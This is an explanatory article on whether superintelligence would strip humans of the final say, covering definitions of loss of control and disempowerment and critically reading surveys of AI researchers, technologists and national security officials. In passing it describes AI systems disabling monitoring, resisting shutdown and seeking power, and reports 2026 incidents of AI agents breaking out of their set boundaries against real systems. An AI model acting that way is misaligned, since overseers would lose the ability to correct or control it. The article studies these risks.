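# Would superintelligence leave humans with no control over decisions? Surveys, expert views and the chimpanzee analogy

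## What it would mean for humans to lose control over decisions

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, three of the founders of computing, all raised the possibility that people might lose control of intelligent machines before such machines existed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the latest edition of a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that experts still disagree about how likely this is. Some find it implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention and take human extinction seriously as a possible outcome.

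Takeover, loss of control and disempowerment are quite different outcomes, though people often treat them as the same. An estimate of the probability of one should not be used as an estimate for another.

### How capable the machine would be

Writers define superintelligence very differently. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 specialists, defines it as "AI that can accomplish any cognitive work far beyond human level" and notes that other authors use the word differently. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mainly from Google DeepMind, gives a stricter definition. It requires a system that would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. AlphaGo does not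 qualify because it is superhuman at only one board game. The report adds that even a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, because physics and the theory of computation limit any intelligence.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a September 2026 bill by the American legislators Sanders and Casar, sets a much lower threshold for superintelligence. Its definition covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks. It also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, regardless of its other abilities. Under the second test, it is true by definition that some superintelligence could take control.

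The largest surveys of AI researchers use yet another threshold, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define it as the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They tell respondents to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, regardless of whether it is adopted.

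Jurors make decisions, and they hold that role because they are human. The definition of HLMI sets that advantage aside. It would also count a machine that could do a judge's work more cheaply, even if no court ever let it try. HLMI could therefore exist in a world where humans still made every important decision. HLMI also need not be much better than human workers, whereas superintelligence must be. The median researcher in the survey gave a 10% chance that AI vastly better than humans at all professions would exist two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance that it would exist after thirty.

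### What goes when control goes

Most definitions of loss of control centre on AI systems that come to operate outside human control, with no clear way to regain it. That is close to the wording of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). The 2026 edition instead describes regaining control as "either extremely costly or impossible", which includes cases where people do regain control but suffer terrible losses. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its emergency response scheme on this distinction between recoverable and irrecoverable cases. It adds that even irrecoverable cases need not end in extinction, since some would leave humanity alive but completely marginalised.

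The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses looser wording, "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues point out that, under this wording, the loss need not be irreversible. If a company could not shut down one of its models for a weekend, that would arguably count. Stix and colleagues prefer to grade cases separately by severity (how many people an event affects and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

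All of these definitions concern control of the AI. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think that people care more about control of other things, such as a reliable supply of food. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. Their example is a farmer who brings in a great harvest but stays hungry because he cannot cook. On this view, people could lose control through the disruption AI causes, even if no machine gains control of anything. They might also keep control of what matters to them without directly controlling the AI.

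Disempowerment is this wider loss, in which humans may survive but no longer have meaningful influence over what happens to them and the world. They lose the final say, meaning the practical ability to set, overrule or reverse the decisions that matter most. The ability has to be practical because, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) observe in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, formal authority could outlast effective influence. A parliament might go on passing budgets that only machines could draft or carry out. But people can keep the final say without supervising every action or understanding every component of a system, much as a board of directors does.

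Losing control over decisions is different from extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki use "extinction" only for the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*, and they note that permanently disempowered humans could be numerous, healthy and prosperous. An argument that AI will end up running the economy therefore does little to show that it will kill anyone. Survey questions often combine the two outcomes. Grace and colleagues, for example, ask about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", so an answer of 10% doesn't show how likely the respondent thinks each outcome is.

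### Three forms of disempowerment

The philosopher Adam Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, notes that "power" has several meanings and uses three of them to define three forms of human disempowerment.

Power over others is the ability to get people to do what they otherwise would not. It can be harmless, as in Bales's borrowed example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their good. It becomes domination when it is illegitimate. A landlord who can evict a tenant at will, and who uses the threat to make the tenant run errands, dominates the tenant. Some philosophers would say that a landlord who merely could make the threat already dominates the tenant, but Bales concentrates on cases where someone exercises the power.

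Incapacitation is a loss of power to do things, in particular to build a decent life with food, shelter and friends. It can happen without orders or threats. If a factory owner drains a river, the villagers downstream can no longer water their fields, although the owner has never told them to do anything and may not know they exist.

Disenfranchisement is the loss of influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. An everyday parallel is a family in a company town who may live very well, with good wages and good schools, while a head office abroad decides whether the town has a future and residents have no part in the decision. Of the three forms, this one is closest to losing the final say. Bales applies it to humanity as a species. Oddly, this means humanity would not be disenfranchised if one human dictator ruled the world through AI, because a human would still be deciding, even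 though nearly everyone else would have lost their influence.

Disenfranchisement also comes in degrees. Bales imagines humans who keep most of the Earth's resources and run a flourishing society while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. Humans would have full say on Earth but none over events at the largest scale. He leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, since the answer depends partly on how bad one thinks it would be.

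Extinction would normally bring disenfranchisement, because the dead have no influence. Disenfranchisement is less likely to lead to extinction, but Bales argues that it could raise the risk by removing a safeguard. Many decisions now rest with people who care whether humanity continues.

### Delegating decisions and losing the means to take them back

People often let doctors, pilots and pension funds make decisions for them, and they keep the final say as long as they can take back the power to decide.

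Suppose the operator of a national electricity grid lets an AI system decide, minute by minute, which power stations run. For the first few years, the operator's engineers still know how to do the job by hand, the contract allows the operator to end the arrangement, and a manual control room is kept ready. The operator has delegated many decisions but can take back any of them. Then the engineers retire and nobody trains successors. The grid becomes too complex for any human team to balance, and automated factories and banks come to depend on its timing. The operator still has the legal right to switch the system off, but doing so would black out the country. The operator has gradually lost the final say without anyone deciding to give it up.

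The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* calls cases like the grid operator's "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions to systems too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the idea to whole economies, cultures and states. In "active" loss of control, AI systems themselves undermine human control, for instance by disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown.

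According to Sienicki and Sienicki, humans lose control when they permanently lose any realistic means of restoring it. As long as they keep effective decision rights, something to replace the AI with, and institutions that can revise the arrangement, they have only delegated. Permanent loss is therefore very hard to establish. A society that has failed to recover its influence after thirty years may still do so in the fortieth, so a claim of permanent loss needs a reason why recovery would remain unrealistic.

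### Four things a survey question has to settle

A percentage from a survey is readable only if the question has settled four matters.

**Must the respondent assume that superintelligence exists?** "If superintelligence exists, will humans lose the final say?" is a conditional question. "Will humans lose the final say to AI by 2100?" is not, and it also depends on whether superintelligence arrives in time. In symbols, with *S* for the arrival of superintelligence by the date and *L* for the loss by then:

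P(*L*) = P(*S*) × P(*L* given *S*) + P(not *S*) × P(*L* given not *S*)

Someone who thinks superintelligence is very dangerous but very distant will give a high probability for the conditional question and a low one for the unconditional question. The unconditional question also needs a date, since avoiding a disaster this century is different from avoiding it forever.

Chin and colleagues stress that control exists at different levels, and that losing it at a lower level does not necessarily mean losing it at a higher one. A city that lets software time its traffic lights hands over thousands of decisions a day but can still ban cars from the centre. They also treat control as relative to a particular person or group, so "humans" is ambiguous in a survey. It may mean the species, most people, or the respondent's own government.

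Definitions of loss of control differ on whether the loss is permanent. The European code leaves open the possibility of recovery, while some scenarios describe a loss that can't be reversed. Survey respondents who aren't told which is meant will presumably make different assumptions too.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay responding to Kulveit and colleagues, disputes the common assumption that losing control over decisions would be harmful. It argues that handing decisions to aligned AI (AI that reliably acts on the goals and values people intend) could be very good, and that refusing to do so could be a grave mistake. Bales makes the narrower point that a cruel dictator losing control over a society is different from a democracy losing it. So a survey respondent who calls the transfer of decisions "very likely" may think it would be good.

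Two invented questions show how much these choices matter.

> Suppose superintelligence exists. How likely is it that AI systems will make most everyday decisions in business and government?

> How likely is it that, by 2100, humans will permanently and against their wishes lose the ability to overrule AI systems on the decisions that matter most?

An engineer answers 80% to the question about everyday decisions because she expects firms and ministries to use whatever is cheap and good, which she doesn't consider sinister. Her answer to the question about overruling AI is 5%, the product of four estimates. She gives superintelligence a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and treats the danger without it as negligible. If it does arrive, she puts the chance that humans lose the final say by that date at 25%. She thinks 60% of such losses would be permanent and two-thirds of the permanent ones would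 be unwelcome (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.6 × ⅔ = 0.05).

Her 80% and her 5% are consistent with each other. A newspaper would make her sound like a pessimist if it printed only the 80% under a headline about machines taking over, and fairly relaxed if it printed only the 5%.

People who think humans will probably lose the final say often argue from an analogy with chimpanzees. Humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees, and the fate of chimpanzees now depends on human decisions in which they have no part. On this view, superintelligence would be to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, so humans would have as little say.

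## Large surveys of AI researchers

Nobody running a large survey seems to have asked AI researchers directly whether humans would keep the final say once superintelligence existed. The closest questions come from a survey of 2,778 researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. Grace and colleagues published the results in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* two years later.

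Surveys of experts on the future of AI go back to at least 2009. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran an early one in 2012 and 2013, and AI Impacts began its own series in 2016, with further rounds in 2022, 2023 and 2024. The 2024 results do not seem to be out. Katja Grace, who leads the series, described them as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, an October 2025 defence of the survey's methods. The latest published answers are therefore from the 2023 round, when ChatGPT was less than a year old, and researchers may think quite differently now.

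### Who answered in 2023

Grace and colleagues collected the names of people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI research venues (five conferences and one journal), and had working email addresses for 18,459 of them. The invitation offered $50 for about 15 minutes' work and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress", so that worries about AI would not affect who took part. About 15% of the recipients answered at least one question, and 95% of those finished the survey.

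The mailing list included researchers regardless of their opinions, which is an advantage over polls of people who have already taken a public position on AI risk. But being experts in AI research doesn't make the respondents experts in forecasting or in how societies lose control of things. Only 10% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

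Grace and colleagues put most questions to a random part of the sample, which kept the survey short. They also wrote several versions of some questions and randomly assigned each person one version. Two large random groups should hold similar views, so if their answers clearly differ, the difference almost certainly comes from the questions. When the questions ask for the same thing in different words, the difference is a framing effect.

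### The chance of extinction or disempowerment

Nearly all respondents estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they did not all see the same wording of the question. AI Impacts' results page, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), lists the three wordings, which differ in the cause they name and in whether they set a time limit.

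| What the respondent had to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean | Answered 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Chance that human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Chance that future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |

Only one of these wordings mentions control. It names "human inability to control" AI as the cause, so it is the most relevant to losing the final say. It also received the highest estimates, which is odd because a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is only one kind that AI advances could cause, and it can't be more probable than all the kinds together.

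Each respondent saw only one of the questions, so none contradicted themselves. The two means differ by 3.2 percentage points, and with samples of this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. The smaller 2022 survey also had medians of 5% and 10% for the same two wordings. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine, an effect psychologists have often found with detailed stories. Whatever the reason, it would be a mistake to treat 10% as the researchers' estimate for loss of control and 5% as their estimate for AI catastrophes of every kind.

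The means with and without the 100-year limit differed by only 1.8 points, which could be due to chance. Respondents either expected most of the danger to fall within a century or did not think carefully about timing.

Grace says in the FAQ that nobody knows how respondents divided their probability between extinction and disempowerment. She suspects that literal extinction may be a fairly small part of it, because some respondents wrote in other risks and AI researchers often seem more concerned about those. If so, the figures are more relevant to whether humans would keep control over decisions than headlines about extinction suggest.

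The three questions cover disempowerment only if it is as permanent and severe as extinction. A researcher who expects machines to run governments and companies well, and most people to be glad of it, could answer 0% to all three while being almost certain that humans will lose the final say. Researchers may therefore think that loss is more likely than their estimates suggest.

Respondents also assigned probabilities to five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), assuming it would exist at some point. On average they gave 23% to "extremely good", 29% to "on balance good", 21% to "more or less neutral", 18% to "on balance bad" and 9% to "extremely bad" (the example given was human extinction). Grace and colleagues report that 68% found good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.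 Among all respondents, 38% gave it at least a 10% chance, down from 48% in 2022.

The average of 9% is lower than the means in the table, even though this question assumes that HLMI arrives and the others allow for the possibility that it never does. The five options probably explain part of the difference. Someone who imagined people living comfortably but without influence could reasonably have put that future under "on balance bad" or even "on balance good".

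### Why the median is 5% and the mean is 16%

The headlines of January 2024 said that researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The same answers have a mean of 16%. Five invented answers show how both figures can be correct:

> 1%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 62%

The median of the five answers (1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 62%) is the middle one, 5%. The mean is their sum divided by five, which is 16%. Four of the five answers are below the mean. If the most worried person had said 20% instead of 62%, the mean would have been 7.6% and the median would still have been 5%.

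The real answers followed a similar pattern, with many low numbers and fewer very high ones. For the question about AI advances without a time limit, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points.

The median is the better guide to a typical respondent because a few extreme answers can't move it, but it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried respondents are. On that question, 47% of respondents answered 10% or more. If all of them had answered 90%, the median would still have been 5%. The mean would have risen, but it is also strongly affected by people who answer 50% to mean "I have no idea". Neither number is a probability that the profession as a whole believes in, and "Researchers see a 5% chance" is a poor summary when nearly half of respondents gave at least twice that figure.

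### Power and the role of humans in decisions

In the survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. In one scenario, powerful AI systems pursue the wrong goals and "reduce the role of humans in making decisions". It ranked tenth by the share of respondents who thought it deserved extreme concern, above only the scenario in which automation leaves people struggling to find meaning in their lives.

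Despite the scenario's low rank, more than 30% of respondents thought it deserved substantial or extreme concern, as they did for every scenario on the list. The share was much higher for false information such as deepfakes (86%), manipulation of public opinion (79%) and authoritarian rulers who use AI to control their populations (73%).

The ranking is hard to interpret, because a scenario may seem concerning if it is likely, if it would be terrible, or both. Grace and colleagues point out that their data can't separate these reasons. The phrase "reduce the role" of humans is also broad, and could describe anything from software that drafts a budget to the end of elected government. A related item, in which a powerful AI with badly set goals causes a catastrophe, came seventh, perhaps because a catastrophe is clearly bad.

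Respondents also seem to have worried more about what people might do with AI than about AI itself. The scenario with authoritarian rulers ranked third for extreme concern, and 47% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern that near-full automation would leave most people economically powerless. Bales would not count rule by a few humans through AI as humanity losing its say, but the result would be much the same for everyone else.

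Respondents also judged how likely it was that at least some of the best AI systems of 2043 would have each of eleven traits. The median answer was an even chance or higher for every trait except "take actions to attain power". Among respondents, 82% thought it likely or very likely that some systems would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% thought it at least likely that some would often surprise humans.

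The typical respondent expected AI to be hard to predict but not to seek power. This is some evidence against active loss of control, but much weaker evidence about the passive kind, in which people hand over decisions they can no longer follow. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 61% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices.

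Many respondents nevertheless took an argument about power-seeking seriously. The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a highly capable system may pursue a goal that differs from what people value, and that it will try to preserve itself and acquire resources because both help it finish its task. After reading a summary of this argument, 54% called the problem very important or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI, but only 31% thought it more valuable to work on today. These answers don't contradict the one about 2043, because people can think an outcome very important to prevent without thinking it more likely than not.

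The survey has no question that names superintelligence. The closest question is about the chance that machines will be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of HLMI, and the median answer was 60%. AI Impacts' results page explains "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper", so a machine no more capable than a good human lawyer, but a thousand times cheaper, could qualify. The 60% therefore includes some futures without superintelligence.

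The median answers of 10% for catastrophe through loss of control and 60% for vastly better AI cannot be divided to estimate the chance of catastrophe given such AI. The result would be about 17%, but different people gave the two answers, and the ratio of two medians is not the median of individual ratios. The 60% also assumes that HLMI already exists, and part of the 10% may come from AI that falls well short of superintelligence. Finding out what researchers believe would follow from superintelligence would require asking them directly.

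### How far wording moves the answers

The largest framing effects in the survey concern dates. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers (HLMI). Others estimated when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 but a 50% chance of fully automatable occupations only by 2116, even though occupations consist of tasks.

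Wording alone may not explain the gap. Respondents who answered about occupations had to consider particular jobs first, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded them how much a job involves. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Still, Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three of the surveys they compared.

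Even the wording of the question affected the estimates. The survey asked half the respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given chance of being feasible, such as 50%, and asked the others for the chance that it would be feasible by a given year. The first wording put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away.

Answers to the questions about extinction or disempowerment seem to vary less, with medians of 5% or 10%, but a test on a different group suggests that they too could depend on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues describe an experiment in which Karger and colleagues asked college graduates for the probability that AI would cause extinction. Some first saw the odds of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were almost a million times lower than those from the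 ordinary question.

If AI researchers behaved in the same way, those who answered 5% might have meant something more like "very small". Grace replies in the FAQ that someone who means 0.0001% but feels obliged to give a whole number would write 0% or 1%. She adds that many respondents gave 10%, 50% and other numbers that are hard to read as slips for tiny ones. Her reply is a good answer to the idea that people merely rounded up, but a weaker one to the possibility that they had no stable estimate until they were asked for one.

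Grace also expects that, if the effect were real, people who thought about the matter at length would come across examples of rare events and lower their estimates. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a higher median (9%) than those who had thought little (5%). But people may think a lot about a risk because it already worries them, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, so this comparison can't show whether reflection raises or lowers estimates.

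Other surveys also suggest that researchers have real but limited concern. In 2019, the median probability that 524 researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 2%. In a 2022 survey of computational linguists, 36% agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century as bad as all-out nuclear war. In 2023, 72% of 216 computer science professors said they were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end", while 17% were pessimistic. The professors' answers are compatible with the other results, because someone can be optimistic overall and still give catastrophe a 5% chance.

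### Whether worried researchers were likelier to answer

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* called the AI Impacts survey speculative and suggested it might be biased towards alarm. Critics have since raised several versions of this complaint, and Grace answers each in the FAQ.

One suspicion is that the funders biased the research, since Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund both support work on AI risk. Grace says that funding for such surveys has been easy to find, so her team had little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money went to paying respondents to reduce bias. She argues that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on removing a bias only to put it back. That seems a fair answer to the suspicion of deliberate bias. Subtler bias in the choice of topics is harder to rule out, but critics can examine the full questions, which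 are public and have hardly changed since 2016.

The more serious objection is that 85% of the people invited did not answer. Grace replies that a 15% response rate is normal or better for a survey of this size. One analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26% and suggested a rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. But this only shows that other surveys have the same problem. If all the researchers who did not answer thought the danger was zero, the median for everyone invited would be zero.

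The results could be biased if the people who answered hold different views from those who did not. The vague invitation made it harder to join or refuse because of an opinion about extinction. Some 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, but they could have seen at most three pages of questions, and only the third mentioned extinction. Hardly anyone who began answering left before the end, though more might have left if the questions about catastrophe had annoyed many of them.

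Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare samples of respondents and non-respondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with more than 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. Of those who did, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI, compared with 58% of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48%, among people with more than twenty years in their field. People with a first degree from Asia were slightly less likely to respond and gave a higher median probability of extinction or disempowerment, 10% compared with 5% for North America and Europe. Correcting for their lower response rate would raise the estimates a little.

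The best evidence in the FAQ comes from respondents who had barely considered the subject. Those who said they couldn't remember thinking about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, or that it had come up in conversation a few times, also gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment. They are unlikely to have taken the survey to promote a cause, so an influx of safety campaigners probably doesn't explain the 5%.

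It does not settle the opposite worry, that researchers who consider such questions foolish refused to take part. Grace knows of a few who did. In the 2024 round she let people who declined give their reasons. Only twelve out of tens of thousands did, too few to support much of a conclusion, and two of them mentioned wanting to avoid consequences they expected from such research.

This defence also makes the 5% look less like the result of expert knowledge. If people who have never thought about a catastrophe give the same median as everybody else, 5% may just be the number that educated people choose for something they consider unlikely but possible.

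Even with no assumptions about the 85% who did not respond, about 1,560 researchers, or 8% of everyone Grace and colleagues managed to contact, put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome. That is too few to establish what most of the field thinks, but enough to refute the once-common claim that nobody who works on AI is worried. Grace gives this as a main reason for surveying researchers.

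### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed over 4,000 AI researchers and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam answers the title question with "Our survey suggests not".

The UCL team distrusts surveys that ask for predictions because it thinks they hide the uncertainty and variety of opinion that are normal in research. Its own survey asked researchers to name, in their own words, the one thing that most worried them about AI. The team had expected researchers to differ sharply from the public. They did differ about AI's benefits, but their views on which risks matter were close to the public's.

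AI Impacts has criticised the survey in turn. According to Grace, only 4% of those invited responded, the organisers were not transparent about how they chose whom to invite, and they apparently excluded 20% of completed surveys. She also found no report of efforts to measure or reduce non-response bias. Grace is not a neutral judge of a rival survey, but a 4% response rate leaves more room for bias than 15%. A larger sample does not correct for bias in how it was selected, and only reproduces that bias more precisely.

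Even if both samples were perfect, the results could look just as different. Imagine a researcher with these beliefs about the next thirty years:

- AI-generated falsehoods will badly damage elections: 90%
- AI will cause mass unemployment: 40%
- Humans will lose control of AI, with extinction or permanent disempowerment as the result: 10%

Suppose a researcher sincerely names elections when the UCL team asks what one thing worries her most, and sincerely answers 10% when AI Impacts asks for the probability of extinction or disempowerment. If all 4,000 researchers shared her beliefs, nobody would name loss of control in response to the open question, but the median answer to the probability question would be 10%. Newspapers could then report either that researchers aren't worried about AI taking over or that they see a one-in-ten chance of disaster.

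Respondents to the open question name only their greatest worry, so a worry that everyone ranks second doesn't appear in the results. Respondents to the probability question always give a number for a particular outcome, even if they would never have thought of it themselves. A researcher's greatest worry also need not be an outcome she thinks is likely. She may give extinction a 1% chance and still name it because it would be so much worse than anything else.

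The AI Impacts survey shows the same apparent conflict in a single sample. Its respondents ranked false information as their top concern and a reduced human role in decisions near the bottom, yet their median estimates of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment were 5% or 10%. Karanam's conclusion is reasonable if it means that most researchers put other worries first, but the open question could not have shown that they consider the danger negligible.

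### Support for slowing down

More recent news suggests that concern has grown. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, the most advanced systems.

The 2023 survey by AI Impacts had found less support for going slower. When asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, 35% of respondents chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. In 2025 Tech Brew reported on a survey in which four in ten researchers opposed developing AI as quickly as possible and 29% supported it. About half of the researchers surveyed thought that AI research would inevitably lead to artificial general intelligence, a system at least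 as good as humans at most tasks.

The questions behind the 35%, 40% and "more than half" figures are too different to establish a trend, though there may well be one. AI Impacts told respondents to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally, which removes the fear that a cautious laboratory or country would fall behind. Someone content with the current pace could still object to developing AI "as quickly as possible". The November result concerns only frontier systems and combines support for slowing with support for stopping. Its reliability also depends on who received the questions and how many answered. Repeating the 2023 question with a comparable sample would be far more informative.

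A researcher can support a slowdown without expecting humans to lose the final say. She may want more time for reasons unrelated to control, such as jobs or privacy. She may also give disempowerment a low probability because she expects governments to slow AI down, and her estimate might be much higher if they did nothing. AI Impacts did not tell respondents what to assume about government action in any of its questions about catastrophe.

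## Specialist polls, interviews and forecasting tournaments

Groups other than AI researchers might also have informative views on human control. Since 2022, organisers of smaller studies have questioned technologists, national security officials, AI safety leaders and people with a proven record of accurate predictions. Some of their questions address who would have the final say more directly than any in the AI Impacts survey.

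These samples are mostly weaker than that of AI Impacts, which invited everyone it could reach who had published at certain venues. Most respondents in these studies volunteered or came through the organisers' own contacts. Their answers can show what some informed people think and why, but the percentages may not match those of any wider group.

### Control over everyday decisions

In the summer of 2022, the Pew Research Center and Elon University asked 540 technologists, academics, business people and activists whether AI-powered systems in 2035 would "be designed to allow humans to easily be in control" of most technology-aided decisions that matter to their lives. Respondents had to choose yes or no. *The Future of Human Agency* (Anderson and Rainie, 2023) reports that 56% chose no and 44% yes.

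The question doesn't mention superintelligence, and a "no" doesn't mean that humans will lose control. Someone who expected people to keep control, but only by searching through pages of settings, should have answered no because of the word "easily". One respondent, who published an answer under the same title, *The Future of Human Agency* (2023), pointed out that the question could mean that such technology is possible, that some of it will exist, or that most technology will be like that. This respondent expected the technology to exist but wasn't sure that people would use it, and gave the example of a credit agency deciding whether someone may buy an expensive item on credit, a decision that AI may well make but that was never the borrower's.

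Many of those who answered no were worried that other people would have control. One of the most common reasons Anderson and Rainie list is that the companies and governments behind these systems have little incentive to give users more control. J. Nathan Matias, who leads a research group at Cornell University, expected society in 2035 to be asking which humans are in control, rather than whether humans are. Someone with that view can answer no and still expect humanity as a species to keep the final say.

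According to Pew Research Center's methods page for *The Future of Human Agency*, the organisers emailed more than 10,000 experts and members of the interested public and encouraged them to pass the link on. About one in twenty replied. Pew calls the results nonscientific and warns against applying them to anyone except the respondents. The split was 56 to 44, so a modest difference in views between those who replied and those who didn't could reverse the majority. The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because people who worry about digital technology and people who build it both had a reason to reply. The methods page also describes the 44% as people who "hope or expect" that humans will easily be in control, which mixes a wish with a forecast.

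Elon University ran a new canvass between December 2025 and February 2026, this time without Pew. Anderson and Rainie (2026), in *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age*, received answers from 386 of the more than 4,000 experts they invited and from others the invitation reached. Of these, 82% expected AI to play a significantly larger role in people's lives within ten years. Asked how much AI would by then "influence, guide or control" people's activities and choices, 19% said "nearly all" and 37% said "most".

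These two shares add up to 56%, which matches the figure in the earlier canvass only by coincidence. The new question combines three very different verbs. A map that suggests a route, for example, influences a driver's decision without controlling it. A respondent who expected AI to advise on everything and control nothing could therefore truthfully have answered "nearly all".

The 2026 report also names the loss of human agency as the experts' greatest worry. That conclusion comes from reading their essays, so the report gives no percentage for it. The essay question also encouraged respondents to write about worries, since it asked about struggles, vulnerabilities and coping strategies. About a third of the respondents expected most people to be more satisfied than dissatisfied with AI's influence over their lives, about a third expected the opposite, and another third expected an even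 balance.

### AI outside human control within ten years

*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners and experts, conducted for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government. Their median estimate of the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%, and 87% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

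They disagreed widely, with the middle half of the answers running from 15% to 75%. This may be partly because they interpreted the question differently. The report's appendices do not include the questionnaire, and its account of the result does not define "outside human control". The phrase could mean anything from one AI agent briefly escaping its operators to a general and lasting loss of control, so two officials with identical expectations could answer 90% and 5%.

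On the loose reading, the event has arguably already happened. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe several incidents, made public in July and August 2026, in which AI models broke through the boundaries set for them and acted against real systems. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Tkeshelashvili as noting that the survey closed just before the first of these, a break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face. The same officials might now give higher numbers or insist on a stricter definition.

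Their other answers suggest that few were thinking of human extinction. A majority put the chance that AI would cause it within fifty years below 1%. Most also put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050 below 10%, though 26% put it at 10% or higher. So the typical official thought it fairly likely that AI would escape human control by 2036 and very unlikely that it would wipe people out in the following forty years.

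Many respondents were probably not thinking of superintelligence either. Their median date for AI that significantly surpasses humans in all domains was 2038, two years after the ten-year period ends, and twenty said it would never arrive. The 33% is therefore largely an estimate about weaker systems, and the chance that humans would lose control if superintelligence existed could be much higher.

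In the survey, 39% of respondents also ranked humans gradually ceding agency to AI among the top three threats from AI to national security, while 72% included deliberate misuse by adversaries. Of those who answered a question about whether operators could detect and correct an AI agent that had exceeded its limits, 48% said it would depend entirely on how the system was built, and 26% thought it would be difficult or impossible.

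Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%, while 12% would accept 20% or more, and 24% were too uncertain to name a limit. The researchers also compared each person's limit with their estimate of the risk, and found that 61% put the risk "at or above" their own limit. The report's foreword presents this as the view of a majority of respondents.

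Only 56 people gave usable answers to both questions, so the 61% represents 34 people, fewer than a third of the sample. Nine of the 34 chose the same range for the risk and the limit. One of those ranges ran from 1% to just under 5%, so someone who put the risk at 1.5% and the limit at 4% would count as "at or above" despite finding the risk acceptable. The other 25 clearly thought the risk was too high, while 22 people thought it was below their limit.

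Half of the survey's respondents put the probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33% or less. The survey therefore does not support Tkeshelashvili's statement at the launch event, as reported by Mauro, that respondents were "very confident" this would happen.

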